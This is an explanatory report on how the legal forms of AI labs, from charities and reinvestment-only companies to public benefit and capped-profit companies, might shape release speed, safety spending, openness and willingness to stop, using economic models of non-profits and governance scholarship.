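# Non-profit and reinvestment-only AI companies, and whether their governance changes what they develop

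## What separates a charity, a reinvestment-only company and a for-profit company

The organisations that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or AI labs, take different legal forms. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and is now a for-profit company controlled by a charity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. A few labs have no shareholders. Many others, including Google's and Meta's, belong to ordinary corporations. Founders, regulators and critics disagree about whether a lab with no owners to make money for would release its systems more slowly, spend more on making them safe, or stop when it should.

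"Non-profit" describes only where an organisation's money may go, not who runs it. Founders can combine almost any rule about money with almost any governance structure.

### Money and control

A surplus is the income left after an organisation has met its costs. Businesses call it profit, a word charities tend to avoid. A non-profit may earn a surplus and keep it. Under the rules of the Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC), the national charity regulator, an organisation can hold on to profit if it has a genuine reason that serves its purpose, such as saving for a building or a reserve. Its non-profit status comes into doubt only if it holds a large profit indefinitely with no use in sight.

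A non-profit may not pay its surplus, or hand its assets, to the people who control it. Lawyers and economists call this the non-distribution constraint, and Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, treat it as the defining characteristic of non-profits. In the United States, section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts charities from income tax, forbids "inurement". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, explains in *Inurement/private benefit* that no part of a charity's net earnings may benefit any private shareholder or individual. The IRS also applies the ban to section 501(c)(4) organisations, which include civic and advocacy groups.

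Wages are the obvious way for a non-profit's earnings to reach insiders, since it may pay its staff, and sometimes its directors, a reasonable amount for their work. Henry Hansmann, the legal scholar whose 1980 article remains the leading economic account of why non-profits exist, warned in a passage quoted by Holmen that non-profits may manage to distribute some of their earnings through inflated salaries and perquisites. The US imposes special taxes on excessive payments to insiders, but its regulations judge "reasonable" pay by what comparable employers, including taxable companies, pay for comparable work. A charitable AI lab can therefore offer a researcher something close to a commercial salary, but it cannot offer shares in itself.

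Control rights are the power to appoint and remove directors or to veto decisions. In a simple company, each share carries both a vote and a portion of the profit. Anthropic separates the two. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes a special class of shares held by trustees without a financial stake. These shares let the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors but give them no claim on profit. A single founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and also has no claim on profit. Another class, held mainly by strategic business partners, has the full financial claim but no vote except where the law requires one.

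Nobody has a claim on a charity's profits, but someone still chooses its directors, often the sitting directors themselves. The non-distribution constraint therefore removes one reward for the people in charge, but it doesn't determine who they are or what else they might want, such as growth, prestige or beating a rival.

### "Non-profit" and "not-for-profit"

Writers disagree on whether "nonprofit" and "not-for-profit" mean different things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, uses "nonprofit" for organisations with a public purpose, such as universities and the Red Cross, and "not-for-profit" for those that serve their own members, such as hobby clubs and homeowners' associations. Few other sources follow this distinction. The ACNC uses "not-for-profit" for the whole field and requires an organisation to be not-for-profit to register as a charity, which is nearly the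 reverse of the Chamber's usage. Fisman and Hubbard use both words in a single sentence for the same organisations. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, puts the American Automobile Association, which calls itself "not-for-profit", in the same category as the "nonprofit" newsroom ProPublica, although the Chamber would separate them because the association is a federation of motor clubs that serve their members. It is safest to read the two words as synonyms and to ask separately whom an organisation serves.

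For AI labs, a more useful distinction is how an organisation gets its money. Some non-profits depend on sales, as for-profits do. The Chamber quotes a charity executive, Ezra Helfand, as saying that non-profits rely on donations, grants and fundraising while for-profits sell goods and services. That describes a food bank, but the Chamber's own list of non-profits also includes hospitals, which are funded largely by payment for treatment. An organisation that depends on donors has to keep them happy, while one that depends on sales has to keep its customers, even if it has no shareholders. A lab that must sell access to its models to pay for the next one is under pressure to keep its customers whatever its charter says.

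From here on, "charity" means a non-profit with a public purpose, usually exempt from tax and, in its simplest form, funded by gifts. A "reinvestment-only company" earns its income by selling goods or services, must put all its surplus back into its purpose, and has no owner who can take profit out or sell a claim on it. Some organisations are both. A non-profit hospital, for example, is commonly a charity in law and operates day to day as a trading business. "Non-profit" alone covers every organisation under the non-distribution constraint.

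### The legal forms

None of the legal forms in the table below is called a "reinvestment-only company". Founders assemble one from existing forms, and whether the company fits that description depends on its detailed terms.

| Form | Who may receive surplus | Who appoints directors | Who can enforce the purpose | Where assets go on closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US 501(c)(3) charity | No private person, beyond reasonable pay | Usually the sitting board, sometimes members | State attorney general; the IRS, through the tax exemption | Another charitable or public use |
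| UK company limited by guarantee | Nobody, if the articles forbid payments to members, as they usually do | Its members | Its members; the charity regulator if it is also a charity | Wherever the articles direct, usually a similar body |
| UK community interest company (CIC) | Private shareholders, up to 35% of profits in total; none if it has no shares | Its members or shareholders | The CIC Regulator; members | Another body with an asset lock, after shareholders recover their capital |
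| German gGmbH (public-benefit limited company) | No private person; other tax-exempt bodies may | Its shareholders | The tax office, by withdrawing the exemption | Public-benefit purposes, after shareholders recover their capital |
| Taxable company with a charity as sole owner | The charity | The charity | The charity, and at one remove the charity's regulators | The charity |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders, without limit | Shareholders, unless the charter gives the power to others | Shareholders with a minimum stake | Shareholders |
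| Capped-profit company (OpenAI, 2019 to 2025) | Investors up to a fixed multiple of their stake, then the charity | The controlling charity | The charity's board; attorneys general, through the charity | Investors up to the cap, then the charity |

Britain designed the community interest company (CIC) for businesses with a social purpose, but only some CICs are reinvestment-only companies. A CIC limited by guarantee has no shares, so it has no dividends to pay. Its members only promise a small sum, typically £1, towards its debts if it fails. Other CICs issue shares, and one of the two standard sets of articles for these companies allows dividends to private investors. The *Community Interest Companies Guidance* (2025), the British government's manual for the form, limits these dividends to 35% of profits in total, with the other 65% going back into the company or to the community. According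 to the law firm Gaby Hardwicke, a company cannot save up unused dividends for later years. Before October 2014, a second limit held the dividend on each share to 20% of what the holder had paid for it. Muckle LLP's *CIC Regulator favours reform of dividend and interest caps* (2014) reports that the regulator wanted to remove that limit because it was cumbersome and potential investors had complained that the rules put them off.

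Other rules stop companies from getting round the cap. A CIC may buy back its shares only at or below the price the holders originally paid. If it winds up, shareholders recover only their capital and any unpaid dividend. Interest that varies with the company's performance is also capped, now at 20%, because a loan whose interest rises with profit works like a share. These rules are known as the "asset lock", which is permanent unless the company dissolves or becomes a charity. They make it hard to strip the assets of a CIC that obeys them, but enforcement is weak. The regulator works with a "light touch" and relies on annual reports and complaints rather than actively supervising individual companies, so a CIC may drift from its purpose for a long time before officials notice.

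A plain company limited by guarantee can remove its ban on payouts more easily. British company law does not itself stop such a company from paying its members. The ban is normally in the articles, which the members can change by a three-quarters vote unless charity or CIC status prevents it. The German gGmbH (*gemeinnützige GmbH*) is also an ordinary company in legal form, with shareholders who vote and appoint the managers. Its ban on payouts comes from tax law, and a gGmbH that removes its asset lock can face up to ten years of back taxes.

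An AI lab that sells its products may not qualify as a charity in the United States. Under the Treasury regulation, as reproduced by Missouri Southern State University, an organisation fails to qualify if more than an insubstantial part of its activities does not further an exempt purpose. Selling chatbot subscriptions to companies might further such a purpose, or it might be just a business. Charities with a large trade therefore often put it in a separate taxable company and own all the shares, as Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, does. Eldar and Orberg, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, define this kind of non-profit control as decisive influence over the subsidiary, usually through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint its board. Non-profit foundations control Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex.

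When a charity is the sole owner of a subsidiary, no private party has a claim on the profit. The subsidiary is in practice a reinvestment-only company, even if it sends some of its surplus to the charity to spend on the same mission. However, the subsidiary's legal form does not prevent the charity from later selling a tenth of the shares, or half of them. Whether it does so depends on the charity's directors and whoever oversees them. OpenAI's capped-profit company was a half-way arrangement that admitted outside investors but capped their returns through its contracts, with no basis in statute.

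Financially, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company like any other. According to Anthropic's filing, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. This duty protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the purpose, but it leaves them wide discretion over how to balance the three. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, a stake worth at least $2 million if that is less. Being harmed by an AI system does not give someone standing to enforce the purpose.

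The forms also differ in how easily an organisation can leave them. A CIC can never become an ordinary company, but a US non-profit can. The Chamber lists the steps, which include a board vote, a notice to the IRS and paperwork from the state attorney general. A charity's assets generally have to stay in charitable use, so whoever takes over the business also has to pay the charity a fair price for it. This is the expensive part, which the Chamber's list omits, and disputes tend to be about the price.

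### A start-up that pays no dividend

Most confusion about these categories comes from young, growing companies that have never paid a dividend and spend everything they earn on more growth. Their bank statements could look like those of a reinvestment-only company, but they are still for-profit, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a start-up will pay its shareholders nothing for ten years and then $100 million a year forever. A buyer who wants a 10% annual return would pay $1 billion for those payments at the end of year ten ($100 million divided by 0.10), or about $386 million today ($1 billion divided by 1.1 to the power of ten). The founders can sell at that price now, a decade before the first dividend. If the company can raise the eventual payout to $300 million a year by reinvesting more, the shares are worth about $1.16 billion today, so the extra reinvestment triples the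 shareholders' wealth.

If the same business were a community interest company (CIC) with shares, private holders could receive at most 35% of the eventual profits, so their claim could sell for at most about $135 million. A reinvestment-only company distributes no profit to private persons in any year, so there is no claim to sell. The business is equally large in all these versions, but they differ in how much of it anyone can turn into private money.

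Anthropic is a larger example of the same thing. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), a news report on the filing, quotes the company as not expecting to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future". It puts operating income for the second quarter of 2026 at $974 million, the first positive figure in the six quarters shown. The company also had contracts to buy computing power totalling roughly $637 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) concluded that every dollar of revenue was going back into the business. That may be so, but in November 2026 the company sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, and the market valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, the sale made thousands of employees millionaires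 and rewarded the venture capitalists who had backed the company early.

Very little of that wealth came out as cash. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares were new, and the money for those went to Anthropic. Existing holders sold the remaining 24 million or so for around $2 billion. The other holders kept their shares, which now had a market price. Holding such shares is enough to affect development incentives, meaning the rewards and penalties for the people who decide what a lab builds, how fast, and when it stops. A shareholder gains immediately from any news that raises expected future profit, such as a successful launch.

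A later board can reverse a reinvestment-only company's policy of paying no dividends, even if the founders sincerely intend never to take the money, as some probably do. Shares also pass to people who never had that intention. A charity's non-distribution constraint is different because the people who would profit from lifting it cannot do so on their own authority, or at least should not be able to.

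### Five priorities to look for

Charters are a poor guide to whether these differences change what a lab does, but five priorities leave evidence that an outsider can check.

Speed of release is the most visible thing that governance might affect. It includes how long a lab holds a finished model before releasing it, whether the lab cuts testing short, and whether it brings a launch forward because a competitor has announced one. Labs seldom publish when training ended, so researchers often have to rely on leaks, court papers or former staff to work out how long a model was held.

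The share of effort that goes to safety is harder to measure. Headcount, budget and computing power can all serve as proxies. Computing power is probably the best, because research teams compete for it and a promise of it is easy to break. Some work, such as stopping a model from making things up, is both safety research and product improvement, so a lab can change its reported share considerably by relabelling that work.

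Openness covers whether a lab publishes its research, test results, training data and model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. More openness is not clearly better, because releasing weights lets outsiders inspect and use a lab's work, but the lab cannot recall them. A comparison of labs should record whether each one leans towards openness or secrecy, and whether commercial reasons explain it.

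A lab's products and revenue show what it will do for money. Most labs sell subscriptions and developer access, but they differ on advertising, military contracts and companion chatbots built to hold attention. A refusal is more informative than a sale, especially when the lab gives up a lot of income.

The three kinds of organization may also differ in their willingness to delay a model, withhold it, or halt training when the risks look too high. The Hindustan Times printed a message from the day of the share sale in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and not to give in to business or political pressure. An executive at a charity could have made the same promise, so it becomes evidence about the company's structure only when a stop costs shareholders real money and it is possible to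 see who had the power to order or prevent it and what each of them stood to lose.

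## Why a ban on paying out profit might change a lab's priorities, and why it might not

Economists disagree about how people run an organisation differently when they cannot pay themselves its profit. Most of the theories come from work on hospitals, nursing homes, schools and relief charities, and each theory applies to an AI lab only if the lab shares the features that the theory relies on.

### Buyers who cannot check what they bought

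Hansmann's 1980 article starts from the problem that some buyers cannot check whether they got what they paid for, so a seller can deliver less than it promised. Parents who pay a nursery cannot watch how its staff treat their child all day, and someone who gives money for famine relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrived. The people in charge of a non-profit cannot take home what they save by cheating, so they have less reason to cheat and buyers have more reason to trust them.

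Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this argument into a small mathematical model. A founder first decides whether a firm will be for-profit or non-profit. The firm then sells one unit at a price P, and the founder chooses its quality, q, only after the buyer has paid. Buyers cannot sue over poor quality because no court can verify it. But they know how each kind of founder will behave, so they offer a price based on the quality they expect.

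Quality costs c(q), which rises faster and faster as q goes up. A for-profit founder keeps the surplus, P − c(q), as cash. A non-profit founder has to spend it inside the organisation on what Glaeser and Shleifer call perquisites, such as better offices, longer holidays or an easier working day. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that a dollar of perquisites is worth only d dollars to the founder, where d is less than 1, because a founder with cash could have bought the same things or something better. Both kinds of founder also suffer a personal loss of b for each unit by which quality falls short of an ideal level, q*. This loss can come from a bad conscience or a damaged reputation.

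By the time the founder chooses q, the buyer has already paid. The for-profit founder maximises

P − c(q) − b(q* − q)

and so raises quality until one more unit would cost b, which is the condition c′(q) = b. The non-profit founder maximises

d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

and stops where d·c′(q) = b. Spending a dollar on quality costs this founder only d dollars' worth of enjoyment, so the non-profit delivers more quality.

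Suppose that c(q) = q²/2, so that one more unit of quality costs q, and that b = 2. The for-profit founder picks q = 2. If d = 0.5, the non-profit founder picks q = b/d = 4. (The ideal q* has to be above 4 for this to work. The examples below put it at 5.)

With this cost function, non-profit quality is 1/d times for-profit quality, whatever the value of b. The constraint multiplies the care that a founder would take anyway. If b is zero, there is no care to multiply, so a non-profit whose directors have no conscience and don't fear a bad reputation will cheat its customers as much as any company would.

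The constraint also weakens as d rises. A charity that pays close to commercial salaries and lets its managers spend the budget freely might have a d of 0.9, which would make q only 2.2. Glaeser and Shleifer think this is why non-profits often fill their boards with donors or people who don't want perks, and why so many schools and hospitals have ties to religious orders that restrict what their members consume.

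### Why a founder would accept the ban

In this model even a selfish founder may choose to run a non-profit, because buyers pay more to someone they expect to treat them well. Buyers would pay z for a product of ideal quality, and m less for each unit by which they expect it to fall short. The table shows the results for three markets, with the same b, d and costs as before. The founder's net gain is the cash, or the perquisites valued at half their cost, minus the founder's personal loss from the shortfall in quality.

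| Market | Form | Quality | Price | Surplus | Founder's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z = 20, m = 4 | For-profit | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| z = 20, m = 4 | Non-profit | 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| z = 20, m = 3 | For-profit | 2 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| z = 20, m = 3 | Non-profit | 4 | 17 | 9 | 2.5 |
| z = 30, m = 4 | For-profit | 2 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| z = 30, m = 4 | Non-profit | 4 | 26 | 18 | 7 |

Where buyers care a lot about hidden quality (m = 4), the founder does better with a non-profit. Where they care a little less (m = 3), the for-profit wins. (The published proposition states this threshold back to front, but the proof in the appendix and the surrounding discussion agree with the table.)

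The last two rows matter most for AI. Buyers there care as much about quality as in the first market, but the business is far more profitable, and the founder prefers the for-profit form by a wide margin. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy perks such as a nicer office. The founders of a lab that began as a charity when nobody expected AI to make money would therefore be more tempted to change its form as the expected profits grew.

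That temptation matters because the argument works only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and keep the surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made non-profit status "a pretty credible commitment". They were thinking of hospitals that converted under rules that restricted how the money could be used, and they conceded that some abuses occurred.

### How well an AI lab fits the model

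Much of a lab's safety work is hard for customers to check. A customer can measure how fast a model answers and how well it writes code, but can't easily find out how long the lab spent looking for dangerous behaviour, or whether a manager overruled a worried tester. Cutting safety work saves the lab money and time. Nursing homes are similar in this respect, and Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients quiet, than non-profit ones.

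A nursing home's patient is the customer or the customer's mother, but if a model helps a criminal write malware, the victims may never have dealt with the lab. Buyers won't pay much extra to protect strangers, so m is small for this kind of quality, and a selfish founder has no commercial reason to accept a ban on payouts to protect them. If a founder does accept it, the constraint works as before, so q is still b/d, but the founder has to care about outsiders to begin with. Glaeser and Shleifer find that founders who care more about quality are more likely to choose the non-profit form, under a technical condition on costs. They suggest that the choice could signal sincerity where people cannot otherwise judge a founder's motives. A lab's founder might be signalling to idealistic researchers who could work elsewhere.

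Non-profit status is only one way to reassure a buyer. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended the model to firms that deal with customers repeatedly, and found that founders prefer the for-profit form when they can sustain a reputation. AI labs sell subscriptions, so their customers return every month and soon notice if answers get worse. A reputation for preventing rare disasters is harder to build, since a careless lab and a careful one may have identical records until a disaster happens.

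Another solution is to let the seller remain for-profit and have a non-profit inspect the product. Glaeser and Shleifer mention diamonds, which for-profit dealers sell and the non-profit Gemological Institute of America certifies. Independent non-profit testers could do the same for AI models if labs gave them access.

In this model, differences between the two forms may also be hard to find in data, because they can match each other on anything a contract can specify and the non-profit is better only on what outsiders struggle to measure. Glaeser and Shleifer offer this as one reason some studies of hospitals found no difference in quality. Comparing AI labs by their scores on public tests would have the same problem.

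In her theory of not-for-profit business, the ecological economist Jennifer Hinton argues more broadly that the important fact about a business is whether anyone has a legal right to take its profit. She argues that profit becomes a purpose in itself when owners have that right, so the business has to keep selling and growing, whereas profit can only be a means to some other purpose when nobody has it. Her main alternative to the ordinary company is what this report calls a reinvestment-only company, rather than a charity that lives on gifts. Her argument is weakest where it infers that nobody will pursue profit if nobody may take it, because growth can be a purpose too. Someone who believes their lab should be the first to build very powerful AI has a strong reason to maximise surplus, even if none of it goes to shareholders.

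### Size, prestige and the next model

The health economist Joseph Newhouse proposed in 1970 that a non-profit hospital tries to maximise the quantity and quality of its care while breaking even. Quality includes the advanced equipment and famous specialists that bring prestige to managers and doctors, and the hospital may buy more of it than patients would choose to pay for. On this view, removing the profit motive lets an organisation pursue other goals, including expensive ones.

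A lab's most prestigious product is a model better than anyone else's. Making one requires a very large training run, the weeks or months of computation that turn data into a working model. Glaeser and Shleifer could assume that d was below 1 because perquisites are things that a founder might have bought with cash. But hardly anyone can buy a frontier training run privately, and for some researchers it may be worth more than the money. If a dollar spent on the next model is worth $1.25 to the people in charge, then d = 1.25 and q = 2/1.25 = 1.6, which is lower than the 2 that a for-profit founder would choose. Even at a charity with no shareholders, they would then skimp on safety to build a bigger model later.

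That number is invented, and nobody has measured d for an AI lab. The direction of the effect depends on what the lab's directors would do with more money. A non-profit is more careful if they would spend it on a quiet life, but it may race if they would spend it on computing power.

Staff may also decide where the surplus goes. In an essay on the governance of non-profits, Glaeser pointed out that their boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation, and argued that many non-profits come to resemble workers' cooperatives. He looked at hospitals, museums, universities and the church, and found strong signs that elite workers had captured all four. He also found that these institutions still performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. At a university, capture might mean light teaching loads. At an AI lab, the elite workers are the senior researchers,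 and if they control the lab, it will do whatever research they find most interesting or most important. That could be safety research, especially at a lab that recruited people for their concern about safety.

### The surplus a lab has to earn

So far, the founder has been free to spend the whole surplus on quality or comfort, but a frontier lab also has to pay for its next training run. A small extension, which is not in Glaeser and Shleifer's paper, shows how much difference this makes.

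Suppose a lab earns revenue of 10 regardless of the quality q it delivers, and must keep a surplus of K for the next run. Delivering quality q costs q²/2, and the lab can spend at most 10 − K on it, so the highest quality it can afford is √(2(10 − K)).

| Required surplus K | Highest affordable q | For-profit chooses | Non-profit chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 2 | 3.16 |
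| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At K = 2 the non-profit can just afford the quality it wants. At K = 8 its directors care about quality as much as before, but the non-profit has to settle for a quality of 2, the same as the for-profit would choose.

A for-profit can also raise money by selling shares. If it needs 8 and raises 6 this way, only 2 has to come from revenue. It could then afford q = 4, although its founder would still choose 2. A reinvestment-only company cannot sell investors a claim on its profit. It can borrow, but lenders want steady income or collateral, and research labs tend to have little of either. OpenAI cited its need for capital when it took on investors in 2019.

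A charity can look for gifts. In the example, a gift of 6 brings the non-profit at K = 8 back to q = 4. Glaeser and Shleifer reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that the founder values each extra dollar of perquisites less as the non-profit grows richer, and they find that gifts then raise quality. An unrestricted gift to a for-profit does not change quality, because each extra dollar of cash is worth as much to the owner as the last.

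However, donors tend to leave when a lab starts selling products. In the model, gifts fall by a dollar for every dollar the organisation earns elsewhere, because donors see that it no longer needs the gifts to keep it honest. The real drop is unlikely to be exactly dollar for dollar, but Glaeser and Shleifer quote figures showing that private contributions covered 53.5% of American non-profits' operating spending in 1964 and 23.6% in 1993. A charitable lab that launches a successful product could become a reinvestment-only company in practice without changing its charter.

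The extension makes two assumptions that favour the pessimists. It fixes revenue at 10, whereas a lab with a reputation for care might earn more from hospitals or banks. It also treats K as fixed, but a lab needs K = 8 because it has decided to compete with the largest models. A lab content to study smaller models, or to stay a year behind, could operate with K = 2. Directors with no shareholders are freer to make that choice. Whether they make it depends on how much they mind being behind, which is again Newhouse's point about prestige.

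### How a company with a mission drifts

A lab that is short of capital can take on investors and try to use its governance to limit their influence. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such a lab will still move towards profit.

The idea of amoral drift comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about listed companies. Suppose a bidder offers a premium for a company, planning to make it dirtier and more profitable. A shareholder who dislikes pollution might be willing to pay $1,000 to prevent the damage, but has perhaps one chance in a million of casting the deciding vote, so she weighs only a tenth of a cent against the premium. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if most of them would have preferred the company to stay clean. Boards anticipate this and make the company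 dirtier themselves before a bidder does. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise share value. Hart and Zingales proposed taking power away from scattered shareholders, for instance through shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted measures of this kind. *Amoral Drift* contends that these measures guarded against the wrong people. It coins "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits. AI labs depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the few technology companies that can supply enough computing power. Researchers with shares can threaten to leave, and a supplier with shares can offer to hire them. The chapter's main example is Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, days after the board dismissed him.

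This argument is stronger against hybrids than against charities. In it, researchers push for profit because they own shares, and a strict reinvestment-only company has no shares to give them. Such a company would still depend on its suppliers of computing power, and it would need another way to keep staff whom its rivals could make rich.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law journal article, Weiss uses "aligned structuring" to mean dividing control and profit so as to put the public interest first. He examines the theory behind such arrangements, because two companies are too small a sample to test them, and ends up sceptical. He uses "alignment stewards" to mean the people who hold formal control without a financial stake, such as a charity's board or a body of trustees. Other people and companies often hold informal control. Venture capitalists invest in stages and can withhold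 the next instalment, cloud companies can withhold computing power, and a celebrated founder can leave.

Weiss uses an example to show that even perfectly public-spirited stewards will give in to pressure from an investor. A start-up has a product worth V to society, and a safety feature would add 10 to that. An investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product at once, without the feature. If the company closes, the value to society is zero, so the stewards release the product.

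| V without the feature | Without pressure | Under pressure | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Release with the feature (5) | No release (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

In the bottom row, the stewards release a less safe product because the alternative is no product. Only a steward who would rather let the company close could refuse, and Weiss considers such stewards harmful too, since they would also block products that do more good than harm. But his example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat to shut the company down. An investor who did so would lose the investment, so a steward known to be stubborn might never have to let the company close.

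Weiss separates conflict costs, which arise when managers gain from something that harms society, from competence costs, which arise when they mean well but misjudge the risk. Stewards without shares have fewer conflicts of interest, but they know less about the technology than the founders do. They may approve something dangerous, or block a harmless product because they suspect the founders of trying to make money from it. How much their lack of knowledge matters depends on the product. Losing control of an AI system for launching missiles would obviously be a catastrophe, and the difficult part is the engineering, which the founders understand better. An AI that picks songs is simple to understand, but an outsider may be as able as a founder to judge its harder-to-understand effect on a country's culture.

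He is also doubtful about caps on investors' returns. A cap matters only to investors who are seeking financial returns. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, and in a survey that Weiss cites, only 11% of corporate venture funds put financial aims ahead of strategic ones. A cap does not stop an investor from gaining early access to a model or a customer for its data centres.

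A cap can also turn an investor against safety spending. In another of Weiss's examples, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million. An uncapped shareholder expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. A shareholder whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls, an expected loss of $2.5 million, and so opposes the feature.

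The arithmetic is right, but it applies to any gamble. Suppose the same company considers a rushed launch with an even chance of making it worth $140 million or $70 million. The uncapped shareholder again expects to gain $2.5 million, while the capped one expects to lose $7.5 million and would want to wait. A cap near the expected payout makes a shareholder cautious about any gamble, so whether it helps depends on which of the lab's choices are gambles. For a lab deciding whether to release a powerful model early, the release seems more likely to be the gamble than the testing.

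Weiss concludes more broadly that aligned structuring is fragile and does too much harm to most start-ups, because it drives away capital and talent. That is a good reason not to impose it on every company that builds an AI product. This objection is weaker for the few frontier labs, which Weiss accepts may have enough bargaining power to withstand those losses.

### The case for shareholders

Shareholders can push a company to cut corners, as the arguments above emphasize, but they can also monitor its managers. If a chief executive wastes money, owners who stand to lose from it have a reason to object and the votes to act. A charity's board may have nobody in that position.

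Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that boards without such owners can fail at their own missions. Their paper, whose abstract LexBlog printed, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for taking investors' money and then letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The only earlier case they know of is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever. In their view, the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they set out to do. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), investors in all three companies supply capital but lack the final say over how managers weigh commercial aims. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI labs, and whether it is the only precedent depends on how narrowly the category is defined,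 since charitable foundations also control listed companies with outside investors, such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more ambitious case for shareholders in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Bostrom proposes that private companies develop it under government regulation, with shares that people and governments worldwide can buy. He compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory.

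He argues that the plan is fair and could be carried out in time. Foreign governments that own part of a lab share in its success and have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds already know how to buy shares, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty first. Companies and their investors might accept the plan, whereas they would fight nationalisation. There would also be an extra check on each project, because it would need the support of both the company and its host government, while a state programme needs only the government's.

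Critics first objected that the largest gains would go to founders and early investors, whom some critics blame for making AI more dangerous, and that the plan would legitimize their fortunes. One answer is that these people invested under the existing rules and that governments can tax very large gains. That is true, but relying on taxes shifts much of the work of sharing the benefits from shareholders to tax authorities.

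Another objection is that more investment means faster development. One suggested remedy is for governments to buy only existing shares on the stock market, so that no new money reaches the lab. These purchases would still raise the share price, which would make the lab's next share issue cheaper and its staff's shares more valuable. Critics also worried that insiders would divert a company's wealth to themselves (known as tunnelling). Defenders of the plan reply that officials and charity executives also misuse their positions, and that nobody has shown companies to be worse.

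Buying shares also may not give investors any control. At Anthropic, trustees without a financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. Investors around the world could own most of such a company's profits and have little influence over what it builds. Bostrom relies on governments to restrain AGI companies, and he accepts that this might require oversight well beyond ordinary regulation. If governments do restrain them, a lab's legal form matters less. Otherwise, shareholders receive the profits if a risky release goes well, but lose at most the value of their shares if it causes a catastrophe.

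### What to expect of a lab

The arguments lead to different expectations about the five priorities. The first four rows of the table concern a lab that has accepted some limit on paying out profit, and the last row concerns a regulated lab with ordinary shareholders.

| Argument | Speed of release | Safety work | Openness | Products | Willingness to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker reward for cutting corners | Slower | More, if directors care about it | More, where secrecy only protects revenue | Refuses some profitable uses | Higher, since no director loses a fortune |
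| Size and prestige | As fast as rivals, or faster | Mostly work that wins recognition | Publishes achievements, guards a lead | Whatever pays for growth | Low if stopping means falling behind |
| Need for capital | Same as a for-profit | Squeezed before each large training run | Falls as sales replace gifts | Same as a for-profit | Low without reserves or donors |
| Drift | Rises as staff and suppliers gain stakes | Falls over the years | Falls over the years | Moves towards what partners want | Power to stop survives on paper, use of it grows rare |
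| Shareholders under regulation | As fast as regulators allow | As much as rules and lawsuits make worthwhile | Financial disclosure, secret methods | Broad and led by demand | Depends on the government |

A single observation will often fit more than one row. A charity that releases its models quickly may be chasing prestige, or it may need the money. The best evidence would come from a charity whose finances changed while its directors stayed the same. If a charity short of money receives a very large gift and slows down, it was probably rushing because it lacked capital. If it spends the gift on a bigger training run, it was probably racing by choice. Detecting drift would require following a single lab for years and comparing the dates when staff and suppliers acquired their stakes with the dates when its behaviour changed.

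## Hospitals and nursing homes under non-profit and for-profit owners

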